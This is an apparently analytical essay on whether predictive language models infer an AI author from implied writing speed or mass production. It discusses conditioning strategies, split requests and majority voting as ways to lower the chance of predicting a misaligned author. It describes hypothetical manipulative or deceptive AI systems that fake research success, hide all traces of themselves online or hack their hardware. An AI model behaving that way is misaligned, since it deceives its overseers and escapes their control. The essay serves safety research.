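Garikaparthi suggests that models learn from their training text how long tasks take people, then give similar durations for themselves. Results from GPT-5 fit this explanation. Its median estimate was 7.8 times too long at the minimal reasoning setting and 3.8 times too long at the high setting. The error shrank because more reasoning made the actual times longer, with no sign that GPT-5 had become better at timing itself.

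Human durations don't fully explain the errors, because if models simply used them, the open models should have overestimated too. GPT-5's typical overestimate would also be far too short for a person on the harder tasks. The regex engine took 12.6 seconds in one set of timing runs, so an estimate about six times too long would be 77 seconds, while a programmer would probably need hours.

GPT-4o's estimates of how long it took to finish a task are also hard to explain as human durations. It estimated 42 seconds for single-answer tasks that had taken 8, but about 30 seconds for a longer data-analysis job that had taken ten minutes. A person would need more than ten minutes for that job, so a model using human durations should have overestimated the time.

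The question's example answers, "30 seconds" and "2 minutes", may also have drawn estimates towards those values, and most of the tasks took less than 30 seconds. A better check of the explanation would be to ask each model how long the same tasks would take a person. If the two sets of estimates were nearly equal, the model would probably be using human durations for itself. Garikaparthi assumes that models can estimate human times reasonably well, but his experiments don't test this.

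#### Why a sixfold error may not matter

A model can infer an AI author from a rough idea that AI systems write much faster than people, even if it can't time itself accurately. At the speed Artificial Analysis measured, GPT-6 Astra writes 8,000 words in 6.1 minutes, including the wait before it starts. A model that overestimated this time sixfold would expect about 37 minutes, or roughly 13,000 words an hour, which is still implausible for a person.

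If a model expected AI systems to be as slow as people, any given speed would seem to it about as likely from a person as from an AI system. The throughput ratio would be close to one, and the inference would fail. Garikaparthi's results don't show an error that large for hard tasks. They also concern each model's own speed rather than the speed of AI systems in general, and training text may contain more information about the latter.

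A false idea of speed may also be easy to correct with information in the text. In one trial, Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off one of its estimates had been, and the model's average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. The tasks before and after the feedback were different, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

### Metadata in pre-training

A model can learn to use a document's metadata only if its training data includes some. Ordinary web text contains bylines and dates, but developers can also add metadata deliberately, as they did for an early model called CTRL. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) explains that CTRL could generate text from metadata alone, and gives the example of a CNN web address that contains a date in 2007 and a few words about a meeting between two leaders.

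Later experiments tested whether such labels help a model learn. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% omits the labels so that the finished model also works without them.

Some kinds of label are more useful than others. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average test performance of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Ratings of educational quality and labels for topic or format did not noticeably speed up training. An address may help because it identifies a particular source, whereas a model can often work out the topic from the first few lines.

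Labels can also weaken a model's ability to draw inferences from text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compared models trained with and without metadata on artificial languages whose hidden properties the researchers controlled. The models trained with metadata were worse at inferring those properties from a short piece of text. A likely reason is that a model that usually gets the answer from a label has less need to learn to infer it.

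If the same is true of authorship, a model trained with labels might respond strongly to a line stating how long a text took to write but miss an implied clue, such as a report's number in a series. These experiments don't settle this, because their labels described a text's source or topic, not its writing time.

Dates would be the most relevant metadata after writing times, but the evidence suggests that language models handle them unreliably. When Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 judge whether newspaper articles were authentic, it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of the Democrats' success in midterm elections that was dated to an odd-numbered year, when no midterms are held.

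The researchers had also planned to illustrate conditioning with a future date, which seemed to make GPT-3.5 attempt a real solution to the alignment problem. After looking into it further, they decided the effect wasn't clearly real and replaced the date with the name of a research group. A single striking response to a changed header is therefore poor evidence that the header caused it. These results are from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models.

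### The article by "an AI writer"

In the 2023 transcript, GPT-3.5 attributed an article on the future of AI to "an AI writer". This is the most direct evidence that a model can infer an AI author without being asked to look for one. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that by the end of the article, the model assigned most of its probability to an AI author.

That goes slightly further than the transcript supports. The researchers generated it at a temperature of zero, where the model always chooses the most probable next token, so the output would have been the same whether "AI" had a probability of 99% or of 30% with every alternative lower. The token probabilities would have shown how confident the prediction was.

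The researchers cautioned that OpenAI's further training may have made the model more inclined to call itself an AI, and that it gave a person's name when the authorship line came first. The article's subject could also have mattered, because articles about AI are more likely than most to mention an AI author. A comparison with a gardening article with the same closing line would have helped to separate the effects.

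GPT-3.5 had also written the text it was judging. Hubinger and colleagues warn elsewhere that a model may recognize its own output, because it can be easier to detect generated text than to generate text that passes as real. GPT-3.5 may therefore have been responding to the article's style, which is evidence about content. The prompt didn't include a writing time or a number of articles, so the transcript can't show whether speed or volume has a similar effect.

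### Assistants told that they are AI systems

Most people now use models that developers have trained as assistants and told that they are AI systems. Such a model has little left to infer about who wrote its ordinary answers. If it already assigns a 99.9% probability to an AI author, even overwhelming evidence from speed can raise that by at most 0.1 percentage points.

This doesn't remove the danger that the inference was supposed to lead to. Hubinger and colleagues consider it highly unsafe to ask a predictive model to predict an AI system, and an assistant starts from that prediction. The danger then depends on which kind of AI the model predicts, and so on whether training has given the assistant a reliably well-behaved character. In Tice and colleagues' experiment on this problem, examples of aligned AI greatly reduced misaligned choices. Speed could still affect which kind of AI the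 model predicts, but there is no clear evidence that it does.

The inference from speed could still matter in three situations.

A base model has had only pre-training, so it has not been trained to identify itself as an AI. It has to infer the author of each document from the text and any metadata.

A user may ask an assistant to answer as an experienced lawyer, or as fifty different reviewers. The assistant then has to predict what those people would write. If the request implies that one lawyer reviewed 400 contracts in one morning, the character may no longer be plausible as a human, even though the assistant's own identity is unchanged.

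An assistant may continue a colleague's half-finished report or write the next message in an email thread. The existing text is under a human's name, but its timestamps may show that it was written faster than any human could write.

In the last two situations, the model could be predicting either of two authors, the assistant or the person it is writing as. An inference about that person may change only the style if the assistant's character determines the output, but it could affect what the document recommends if the person's character does. Marks and colleagues' account of assistants as one refined character among many is consistent with both possibilities, so only experiments can show which is more common.

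The model could also infer that the request is made up. Hubinger and colleagues note that if an observation is improbable enough, a model may assign a higher probability to somebody having written it as a prompt than to it having really happened. This inference is especially reasonable for an assistant, whose further training consists largely of people's requests. A user who writes that an analyst produced 600 reports today has probably invented the figure. If the model treats the figure as invented, the claim should have little effect on the predicted author, much like an impossible speed in a work of fiction.

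### A direct test

A direct test would give a model the same text several times, changing only the stated time or volume, and measure how the predicted author changes. None of the experiments above does this. Hubinger and colleagues propose several related experiments in their list of open problems. One is to show a model an expert and an amateur demonstration of a task and ask which is more likely to come from an AI. Another is to measure how the probability of the sentence "this was written by an AI" changes when a model reasons step by step. These examples vary quality or the prompting method, but the same measurements would work for speed.

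The text should be a human-written report, so that the model can't respond to signs of its own style. It should also be unpublished, because the model may remember who wrote a published one. The header could vary as follows.

| Header | What an inference from throughput predicts |
|---|---|
| Written over three weeks | Little change from a header with no time |
| Written in four minutes | A much more probable AI author |
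| Reading time: four minutes | Little change, since this says nothing about writing |
| Written in four minutes, dated 1995 | Little change, since no AI could have written it |
| One of 600 that day, by one author | A more probable AI author |
| One of 600 that day, by 600 authors | Little change |

The reading time tests whether the words "four minutes" have an effect by themselves. The 1995 date tests whether the model treats speed as evidence or has only learned to associate short times with machines. When the date is 1995, the model should treat a false record as the most likely explanation. The report must not mention anything later than 1995, because that would give the model another reason to distrust the date.

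#### Measuring the byline

To measure which author the model predicts, the experimenter adds a line such as "This report was written by" and reads the model's probabilities for possible endings. Several endings can mean the same thing, so the experimenter has to add up the probabilities of "an AI system", "a language model" and similar phrases, and do the same for human authors.

Because the text stays fixed, the prior odds and the content ratio should cancel out when comparing two headers:

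odds with four minutes / odds with three weeks = throughput ratio for four minutes / throughput ratio for three weeks

Suppose a model gives an AI byline a probability of 2% after the three-week header and 30% after the four-minute one (these figures are invented). The odds rise from 1:49 to 3:7, a factor of 21. If three weeks has a throughput ratio of about one, then four minutes has a ratio of about 21. We would expect this from a model that assigns a probability of about 4% to a human-written report carrying a false short time. A much larger factor would suggest that the model treats the header as reliable, and a factor near one would suggest that it ignores the header.

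The authorship line should appear at the start in some trials and at the end in others, because its position seems to have mattered for GPT-3.5. The model can use only the header when the line comes first but can also use the report when it comes last, so comparing the two positions shows how much the text itself contributes.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a more flexible version for models trained with metadata. If developers insert tags giving the date and address at random points in the training documents, a researcher can start such a tag anywhere in a text and see how the model fills it in. Tags for the author and writing time would allow the same measurement, with less risk that an odd closing sentence affects the result.

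#### Measuring the continuation

A predicted byline isn't enough to show whether a model has inferred an AI author, because AI-written documents often carry a person's name. A model could assign a high probability to an AI author and still predict a human byline, especially if it also assigns some probability to somebody hiding the AI's involvement. A model could also name an AI as the author without changing how it continues the text.

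The test should therefore also measure the next part of the document. One way is to compare the probabilities the model assigns, after each header, to two real continuations, one by the person who wrote the report and one by an AI system. If the four-minute header raises the model's probability that the author is an AI, the AI's continuation should become more likely relative to the person's.

Such a change could also occur because the header suggests a hurried person. A short writing time could make briefer or more careless text more probable under the model without making an AI author more probable. Adding a third continuation, written by the same person in a rush, would help to separate these explanations. If its probability rises more than that of the AI's continuation, the header probably suggested haste.

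Harmful continuations would be much harder to measure. In the invented example, the probability of an AI author rises from 2% to 30%. If 1% of predicted AI authors are misaligned, the probability of a misaligned author rises from 0.02% to 0.3%. Even if every misaligned author did something recognizably harmful, a thousand continuations after the four-minute header would include only about three harmful ones from such authors. To detect the difference, an experiment would need many thousands of samples or a setting in which misaligned authors are more common.

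#### Interpreting the results

Running the test on a base model and on the assistant trained from it would show whether the further training removes the effect. The assistant should do the task in at least two ways, once as itself and once while continuing a document in a human's name. Asking it who wrote the report would be a different test, because an assistant might conclude that the author was an AI when asked but not use that conclusion while writing.

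If the headers had no effect, the experimenter would still need to find out why. The model might lack an accurate estimate of how long such a report takes people, which the experimenter could check by having it estimate the time for several reports of known duration. It might also misread the interval, as the smaller models in Wang and colleagues' experiment often did. If it estimates the times well, reads the interval correctly and can state that AI systems write quickly, then it has the relevant knowledge and either doesn't use it to predict the author or doesn't accept the header as accurate. Independent evidence for the short time, such as an email that confirms it, should then change the prediction only if the model had rejected the header.

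## Requests that imply fast or mass production

A user can accidentally imply that text is being produced faster than a human could write it. Someone who wants an answer soon may mention a deadline, and a program that sends requests in bulk may number each one. Both details can affect what kind of author a predictive model infers.

This matters most for a base model, or for an assistant writing as a particular person, because an assistant answering as itself already predicts an AI author. The rewordings below are precautions that follow from the theory, but nobody seems to have tested whether they change the author a model predicts.

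### Four requests

The request "Write this in ten minutes" implies a writing speed only if we know how long the text is. A 300-word email would require 30 words a minute, which is normal for composing. A 1,500-word briefing would require 150 words a minute, or 9,000 an hour, just under the limit above which an hour's output is implausible for a person. Somebody could dictate that fast if they already knew exactly what to say. If the briefing is polished and full of figures, a good predictor would infer that an AI wrote it or that the author already had most of it ready. The user probably just wants the answer soon, and how soon it arrives depends on the machine's running time, so the request doesn't need to mention ten minutes.

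A request to "produce 300 product reviews today" would require 24,000 words if each review has 80 words. That is more than twice what a person could write on an exceptional day, though still below the 75,000 words at which a day's output becomes implausible. The writer would have to finish a review every 96 seconds for eight hours. Testing the products would be a bigger problem than typing, since half an hour with each would take 150 hours. A good predictor would therefore infer that the writer is an AI, or a person inventing opinions about products they had never used. A model predicting that dishonest person might write empty praise.

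Three hundred customers could easily write these reviews over two years. A shop that needs realistic text to test its review-sorting software could describe that situation in its request instead. Publishing the results as real customers' opinions would deceive shoppers regardless of the wording.

"Article 457 of 1,000" gives a volume but no time period. At 800 words per article, the series would total 800,000 words, which would take one person 3 to 16 years at an ordinary pace. A weekly columnist would reach number 457 after almost nine years, but would be unlikely to know the final total by then. A fixed total suggests a planned series, such as an encyclopedia with many contributors or a website that fills its pages automatically. A good predictor would consider both possibilities and favor AI more if the page is recent. The number probably only keeps the files in order, so a program can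 put it in the file name instead of the request.

A request for a full research programme by next week is the most extreme of the four. If the experiments and analysis would take five researchers three years, or about 750 working weeks, one person with a week would have to work about 750 times as fast as each of them. Extra people wouldn't solve this, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. An AI couldn't complete three years of laboratory work in a week either. A good predictor would infer that a long project is about to end, or that somebody, possibly an AI, invented the results.

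If the user adds that the project began three years ago, the deadline becomes ordinary. But the model has no data from the project, so it would still have to invent the findings. The model would be more useful writing a plan, which a researcher could draft in a week.

| Original request | Rewording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Write this in ten minutes | Write a 1,500-word briefing on the new parking rules | No stated time |
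| Produce 300 product reviews today | Customers left these 300 kettle reviews on the shop's website between 2012 and 2014 | More people and a longer time |
| Article 457 of 1,000 | Write an article about soil drainage for a gardening encyclopedia | No stated volume |
| A full research programme due next week | Write a ten-page plan for a three-year research programme | Less work |

### When the user is in a hurry

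Telling a model that the user is in a hurry is different from telling it that an author worked fast. Wang and colleagues tested how a user's hurry affects six models, using 2,017 questions about common sense, mathematics and science. In the normal version, they asked for step-by-step reasoning and an answer. In the urgent version, they added a sentence chosen at random from a list, such as a statement that the user was in a big hurry and wanted the answer quickly. They ran each version five times.

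| Questions | Average change in length | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense (OpenBookQA) | −10.6% | −0.4 to +0.9 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | −8.4% | −0.3 to +0.9 |
| Difficult science (GPQA Diamond) | −5.5% | +0.2 to +4.1 |

The answers became shorter in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. Accuracy hardly changed on the easier questions. On the difficult ones, three models gained about three or four points, possibly because they did less unnecessary reasoning. But the difficult set has only 198 questions, so four points is about eight questions, and some of the gain may be chance.

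Wang and colleagues are unsure why the answers became shorter. The models may have shortened them because fewer words take less time to generate, or they may simply have learned to associate "quick" with "brief". A third version that requested a brief answer without mentioning time would help separate these explanations.

They also had four of the models search a grid for a bomb while a clock ran down as their reasoning got longer. Two wrote less as the remaining time fell, while one that was already concise barely changed. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because a prompt about a ticking bomb also suggests brevity.

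Neither experiment measured whether the models predicted a different author. A human expert would also give a shorter answer to someone in a hurry, so a shorter briefing in response to "write this in ten minutes" isn't evidence that the model has inferred an AI author. A user who wants a short answer can avoid the ambiguity by giving a word limit.

### Choosing a remedy

Stating a longer time works well if the original time was the only problem. In the earlier example of a 6,000-word report, people took a median of 20 hours and the prior odds of an AI author were 1 to 99. The table shows how the odds depend on the stated time, assuming the model treats that time as accurate and an AI would almost certainly finish within five hours.

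| Finished within | People who would manage it | Odds of an AI author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.009% | 100 to 1 |
| 5 hours | 4% | 1 to 4 |
| 10 hours | 19% | 1 to 19 |
| 20 hours | 50% | 1 to 50 |
| 40 hours | 81% | 1 to 80 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra hours. Increasing the time from one hour to ten reduces the odds by a factor of about 1,900, but going from ten to forty reduces them only about fourfold, so the user doesn't need to claim that a report took months.

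Saying that more people did the work helps explain a large number of separate documents, but it does little to explain a single report whose steps must be done in order. The group also has to be believable. A shop might well have 300 customers who write reviews, but a small gardening website with 300 specialist writers would need explaining.

Conditioning on details about time and people can raise the odds that a manipulative AI exists. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a post written under Hubinger's mentorship, recommends the broadest condition sufficient for the outcome the user wants. It assumes that a manipulative AI, if one exists, would make sure the user's condition comes true. A condition that would have a one in eight chance without such an AI therefore multiplies the odds of one by eight.

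A commenter suggested picking at random from several conditions, so that the AI couldn't anticipate the choice. A reply gives an example with four conditions, only one of which can happen, each with a probability of one in eight. An AI guessing which one the user will pick is right a quarter of the time, so the odds only double. The odds also double if the user conditions on any one of the four happening, which has a probability of a half, so in this example random selection is no better than a vaguer description.

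By this reasoning, "over the spring" is safer than "from March 3 to May 24". For routine work the difference should be small, because an ordinary AI has no reason to choose particular dates. The exact dates are then about equally improbable whether a human or an AI wrote the text, so they cancel out of the likelihood ratio.

Requesting less text works even if claims about time and people have no effect on the model. If 40 reviews would reveal the same faults in the shop's software as 300, the shop can request 40. Those total 3,200 words, which one person could write in an exceptionally productive day.

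Limiting a request to what a human could plausibly produce reduces the output, although the user may get better work instead. Hubinger and colleagues suggest predicting a researcher who is in a good mood and slept well the night before, since people's best and worst days differ a lot. One such day is entirely plausible, but a hundred in a row are much less so, even though each is within the researcher's ability.

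Leaving the time out of the request is the simplest remedy, but it works only if nothing else in the request suggests an inhuman rate. The model then infers the most plausible time, which for a single 8,000-word report could easily be a few weeks of human work.

The result can be different if the volume is still visible. Suppose a request shows a website with 1,000 long articles under one name and no dates. A person would need years to write them and an AI only days, so the period the model infers depends on which author it finds more likely. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 1% of human-written websites and 20% of AI-written ones have this many articles under one name. The likelihood ratio is 20, so prior odds of 1 to 3 in favor of an AI, roughly the odds for text on a recent web page, become almost 7 to 1. Removing the number of articles as well would return the odds to 1 to 3.

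### How long a period to state

A longer stated time can be dangerous when the request is for a research breakthrough, because somebody may build a dangerous AI if the period lasts for years. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider limiting predictions to the very near future, but this makes it less plausible that humans would succeed. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* describes the same two risks. It argues that a thousand years of simulated history would probably include a misaligned AI, while ten years might not.

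The invented figures below show how these risks can combine. Each percentage in the middle columns is a joint probability. For example, the 2% is the probability that a misaligned AI exists within five years and succeeds in faking a solution.

| Stated period | People succeed | A misaligned AI fakes success | Odds of AI to human | Chance that an apparent solution is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 | 67% |
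| 5 years | 5% | 2% | 0.4 | 29% |
| 10 years | 20% | 15% | 0.75 | 43% |

Five years is the safest of these periods. Extending the period from one year to five makes human success 50 times as probable and a fake only 10 times as probable. Extending it from five years to ten makes a fake 7.5 times as probable but human success only four times as probable. Even at five years, the 29% chance of a fake is far too high for anyone to trust the solution.

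The best period also depends on how likely it is that a misaligned AI already exists. Suppose this adds three percentage points to the probability of a fake in every row. The odds become 32, 1 and 0.9, so ten years is slightly safer than five. A short period offers less protection against an AI that already exists, because that AI can fake success however short the period is.

Some conditions may be too improbable to be worth using at all. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* gives a lower limit:

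lowest acceptable probability = odds that a manipulative AI exists × odds that another plan would succeed

If the odds of a manipulative AI are 1 to 1,000 and another plan would succeed with odds of 4 to 1, the limit is 0.4%. The table gives a human solution within one year a probability of 0.1%, so the user would do better with the other plan. The post warns against going anywhere near the limit, which would require extraordinary confidence in the forecasts. The rule also treats any output from a manipulative AI as a total loss, so it suits attempts to solve the alignment problem much better than requests for gardening articles.

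For routine work, the user can usually state a longer period without this risk. Two extra weeks for a report leave almost no time for somebody to build a superintelligence. The user can also set the work in the past, as in the rewording about kettle reviews. The years 2012 to 2014 give the customers plenty of time and come before AI systems that could have written convincing reviews. This works only if the kettles were on sale then; otherwise the dates would look false.

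### Genuine tags in training

A model may doubt a statement that a report took three weeks. Hubinger and colleagues propose tagging training documents with their dates and web addresses, which could make some claims of this kind more credible because a user could later put such a tag in a prompt. If the tag gives a future date and the address of a reliable website, the model should be more likely to predict a real article from the future than a present-day article pretending to be from the future.

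Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit to keeping training tags as accurate as possible, and to make that commitment as obvious to the model as they can. They think users can still supply inaccurate tags, provided none appeared in training. Ideally, the model learns to predict only what the developers' data collection would record. If that process never recorded a false tag, training gives the model no basis for predicting one. But they acknowledge that false tags could be a problem if the model instead learns to predict any text that resembles its training data, including what users type.

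The training condition may also become harder to meet over time. If users publish conversations that contain false tags, developers may collect them to train the next model. Unless the developers find and remove the false tags, that model could learn that tags are sometimes untrue.

Developers can't calculate throughput from dates and addresses alone, so they would also need tags for when the work started and how many authors it had. They could get some of this from edit histories, but for most web pages nobody has recorded how long the writing took.

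Experiments with address tags have so far aimed to make training more efficient, not to control the predicted author. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed information about each document's domain also sped up training, but coarse labels made no noticeable difference. Exact writing times might likewise be more useful than a label such as "written quickly", but these results are only weak evidence for that because they concern training speed.

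Tags can also make it harder to leave information out. A user who omits the date to avoid implying a speed might get worse writing, unless the model's training ended with unlabelled text, as in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*.

Even with tags, a model may treat an improbable request as a prompt rather than a record of real events, especially since its training data probably include other people's prompts. Hubinger and colleagues warn that it might then predict a longer prompt. For example, it could continue "Produce 300 product reviews today" with an instruction about the length of each review instead of a review.

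A second model could reject artificial-looking conditionals before the main model receives them. Users could also omit anything they can't fake convincingly, such as a full camera image from the future. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that these measures would completely hide that a prompt is fake. They compare recognizing a fake to checking the factors of a very large number, which takes only a multiplication, although finding the factors may be practically impossible. Omitting the details that are hard to fake could also give the model evidence that the prompt is fake.

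They are more hopeful about a model that recognizes a prompt as a prompt but still predicts what would follow if its contents were real. They expect developers to work on this for commercial reasons, since a model that only extends prompts is hardly useful. Current assistants carry out requests instead of extending them, so developers have largely solved the practical problem. But an assistant can write 300 kettle reviews without treating them as the work of 300 customers writing between 2012 and 2014. Good reviews alone therefore don't show that the rewording has changed the author the model predicts.

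## Dividing a large job among separate requests

Suppose a company needs 300 market reports of 2,000 words each by tonight. One request for all of them would imply 600,000 words in a day. The company could instead send 300 requests, each for one report by an analyst who spent a week on it. The machine may finish them all within an hour, but that speed isn't stated in any of the requests, so for each one a predictive model only has to account for one analyst's work over one week.

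Hubinger and colleagues suggest dividing alignment research among many parallel runs, each on a different part of the problem, because little research fits into a short stated period. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* describes the same approach, with the users combining the results themselves.

Somebody has to divide the problem first, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the model could help by predicting what researchers would write about promising ways to do it. But people and models find different subtasks easy, so a division that suits human researchers may not suit the model. Asking the predicted researchers to plan around an AI's strengths would imply that AI systems exist in their world, which could make the model more likely to predict an AI author.

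### When dividing a job reduces the risk

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* compares one request with two for a plan that has two independent steps. The steps would succeed with probabilities x and y if no manipulative AI existed, and n is the probability of no such AI before the user adds any conditions. If a manipulative AI does exist, it makes every condition come true. The probability that no such AI is behind the results is then:

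one request = nxy / (nxy + 1 − n)

two requests = nx / (nx + 1 − n) × ny / (ny + 1 − n)

The table shows the results when n is 0.99.

| Probabilities of the two steps | One request | Two requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 50% | 82% |
| 90% and 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% and 90% | 99% | 98% |

Dividing the plan into two requests helps a lot when both steps are unlikely, because a single request multiplies their improbabilities. When both steps are likely, dividing the plan helps little, and the extra request adds another chance of getting a manipulative AI. In this model, two requests are safer than one if the probabilities of the steps add up to less than about one.

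The trade-off is different for routine work. Suppose the probability of an AI author is 90% given a single request for all 300 market reports and 1% given a request for one report, and that 1% of predicted AI authors are misaligned. The separate runs are independent.

| | One request | 300 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one report by a misaligned author | 0.9% | 3% |
| Average number of such reports | 2.7 | 0.03 |

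Separate requests raise the chance of getting at least one bad report, but they reduce the average number of bad reports by a factor of 90, because a misaligned author no longer writes the whole set. They are the better choice if each bad report does limited damage, but the worse one if a single report could be catastrophic, as Hubinger and colleagues assume text predicted from a malign superintelligence could be.

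### Research that appears overnight

The benefit of separate requests can disappear if the user feeds the results of one into the next. Suppose a first run predicts a year of research, and the user gives it to a second run as existing work. The researchers in the first run had a year to do the work, but in the second run, a year of research that nobody knew about yesterday is available today. Hubinger and colleagues point out that research is less likely to appear this suddenly than over a year, so the second conditional is less probable than the first.

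Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, considered a repeated version of this in 2022. The user would ask for research from five years ahead, condition the model on that research existing today, and then ask again for research from five years ahead. Jermyn rejected the idea because the sudden appearance of future research would almost certainly mean that a powerful AI was involved, and that AI could well be deceptive.

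The danger grows quickly with each import. The table uses the earlier baseline probability of 0.01% for a misaligned superintelligence. It also assumes that each import makes the research 100 times less likely to appear without such an AI, which is an invented figure.

| Research presented as existing today | Probability without such an AI | Estimated probability that the AI exists |
|---|---|---|
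| 5 years' worth | 1% | 1% |
| 10 years' worth | 0.01% | 50% |
| 15 years' worth | 0.0001% | 99% |

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues add that this can't continue indefinitely, because the model will eventually conclude that a predictive model like itself produced the research. They call this conclusion dangerous even though it would be correct, since the model may not expect the most likely such system to be aligned. A more basic problem is that when a model believes it is predicting itself, whatever it writes is an accurate prediction of what it would write, so it's hard to guarantee anything about its output.

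Researchers disagree about whether models can recognize their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models and found that they consistently failed. But *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites several studies in which models succeeded. In one of them, a small Llama 3 model trained to follow instructions could recognize its own text, while the base model did poorly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and mentions a study in which models chose whichever answer seemed best, regardless of who wrote it.

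However, a model doesn't need to recognize its own work to infer that an AI wrote it. The models in *Know Thyself?* tended to attribute text to the GPT and Claude families, especially if it was good, but a model that wrongly attributes its own research to Claude has still inferred an AI author.

Users can still learn from one run before starting another. Jermyn objects to putting the research into the next conditional, not to reading it and thinking of a better question. He suggests asking what researchers five years from now wish they had worked on instead, then starting new runs on that topic. The new request needs to contain only the topic. A very detailed question could still cause trouble, because asking for the consequences of an unknown theorem implies that somebody has already proved it.

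### Details that reveal the total

Even if no results pass between requests, other details can reveal the size of the whole job. This is a particular risk when software divides the job automatically. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) describes systems in which a coordinating layer splits up a task, assigns roles to AI agents and passes information between them, and it calls central coordination the current standard for high-precision tasks. The coordinator has to know about all the parts, but it can leave the total out of the individual requests.

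| Detail in the request | What it reveals | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "Part 214 of 300" | The size of the job | Number the files after the model has written them |
| A list of 300 files, all saved this morning | The size and the speed | Provide only the file the model needs |
| "See the companion report on Lyon, finished an hour ago" | Another report by the same team and when they finished it | Add cross-references later |
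| "Match the style of the other 299 reports" | The size of the job | Provide a style guide |

If 300 reports share a timestamp from this morning, the timestamp is evidence of mass production only when the model is shown several reports together, since an analyst could easily have finished one report this morning.

A narrow topic can also suggest that a report belongs to a series. If someone wrote a long report on street lighting in one small town, similar reports probably exist for other towns. But each town could have hired its own author, so a series is weak evidence of how fast anyone worked.

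#### Merging the parts

The user reveals the most about the size of the job when asking the model to merge all the reports, because that request contains all of them. The user could describe an editor working through a large archive over several months. At 250 words a minute, reading 600,000 words takes 40 hours, so three months is plenty of time to read the reports and write a summary.

But this description explains only the merging. If all 300 reports carry one analyst's name and today's date, no analyst could have written them all, however long the editor takes to merge them. Without the names and dates, they could be an ordinary company archive that many people built up over years, so the description is reasonable for market reports. It works less well for a collection of major discoveries that nobody has heard of, because that would be surprising in any archive.

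The reports may also be too similar to have come from many analysts. A clue too weak to matter in one report can become strong across all of them. If each report favored an AI author by a ratio of only 1.02, and the clues were independent, the combined ratio would be about 380. Clues from the same model's style are unlikely to be independent, so the real ratio would probably be lower. The request to merge the reports would still contain more evidence than any of the original requests.

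Merging in stages reduces how much text each request contains. The user could have the model summarize the reports in groups of ten, summarize the 30 summaries in groups of ten, and then combine the last three. This takes 34 requests, each containing at most ten documents. But a harmful claim in one report could still end up in the final summary. If the company only needs the reports in one file, ordinary software can join them without the model.

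### The risk over 300 runs

If each run has a probability p of predicting a misaligned author, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run has a probability p = 0.001 of producing a misaligned prediction, 300 runs have about a 26% chance of producing at least one. Hubinger and colleagues put the practical limit at roughly 1/p runs, or 1,000 here, because that many runs would produce one misaligned prediction on average.

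If all the runs must turn out the same way, the chance stays at 0.1%, no matter how many there are. This happens when the model's predictions effectively settle whether a misaligned AI is behind the text, and only the user is uncertain. If the model's predictions are themselves uncertain, each run is a new draw from its probabilities.

There are also cases in between, as in the middle row below.

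| Source of the uncertainty | Risk in one run | Risk in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts a misaligned author in 0.1% of runs | 0.1% | 26% |
| There is a 1% chance that the model does so in 10% of runs, and otherwise it never does | 0.1% | 1% |
| There is a 0.1% chance that the model always does so, and otherwise it never does | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The average number of misaligned predictions in 300 runs is 0.3 in every row. Correlation concentrates these predictions in fewer cases without reducing the average. That helps a lot if one misaligned prediction is as disastrous as 300, but not if the damage grows with each one.

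*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* expects a capable model to be much less uncertain about the world than its users are, which would make the runs more correlated. But a manipulative AI could counteract this by keeping all signs of itself off the internet. The model would then remain unsure whether such an AI existed, and different runs could give different answers.

The independent case seems more realistic for routine reports. Both people and AI systems write market reports, so even a model that knows a great deal about the world can be unsure who wrote a particular one.

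#### Majority voting

Hubinger and colleagues suggest reducing the risk by comparing similar runs and taking the majority answer. Suppose the user runs each of the 300 parts three times. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least two of the three predict a misaligned author is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = about 0.000003

Over 300 parts, the chance of at least one misaligned majority is about 0.09%, compared with 26% without voting. But voting takes 900 runs, so the chance that at least one run predicts a misaligned author rises to 59%. Hubinger and colleagues warn that voting is safe only if such a prediction isn't catastrophic by itself. It might be, they say, if the predicted AI tries to hack the computers it is running on.

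Voting also requires answers that the user can compare, such as numbers or choices between options. Three reports written in different words may have no majority.

Correlated errors limit the benefit further. *Hidden Clones* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a group of k correlated votes is worth, where r is the correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

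If r is 0.5, fifteen votes are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more votes can never raise that above two. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) likewise shows that adding voters doesn't guarantee a reliable majority if their errors are correlated.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found evidence of this problem when it tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Giving weaker models an equal vote probably explains some of the difference.

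*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer. Repeated runs of a single model may be even more alike. The paper measured factual mistakes rather than predictions of misaligned authors, but voting fails in both cases if most of the runs go wrong together. Voting therefore helps most when the runs are independent, which is also when the risk that at least one of them goes wrong is greatest.

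### Work that has to happen in sequence

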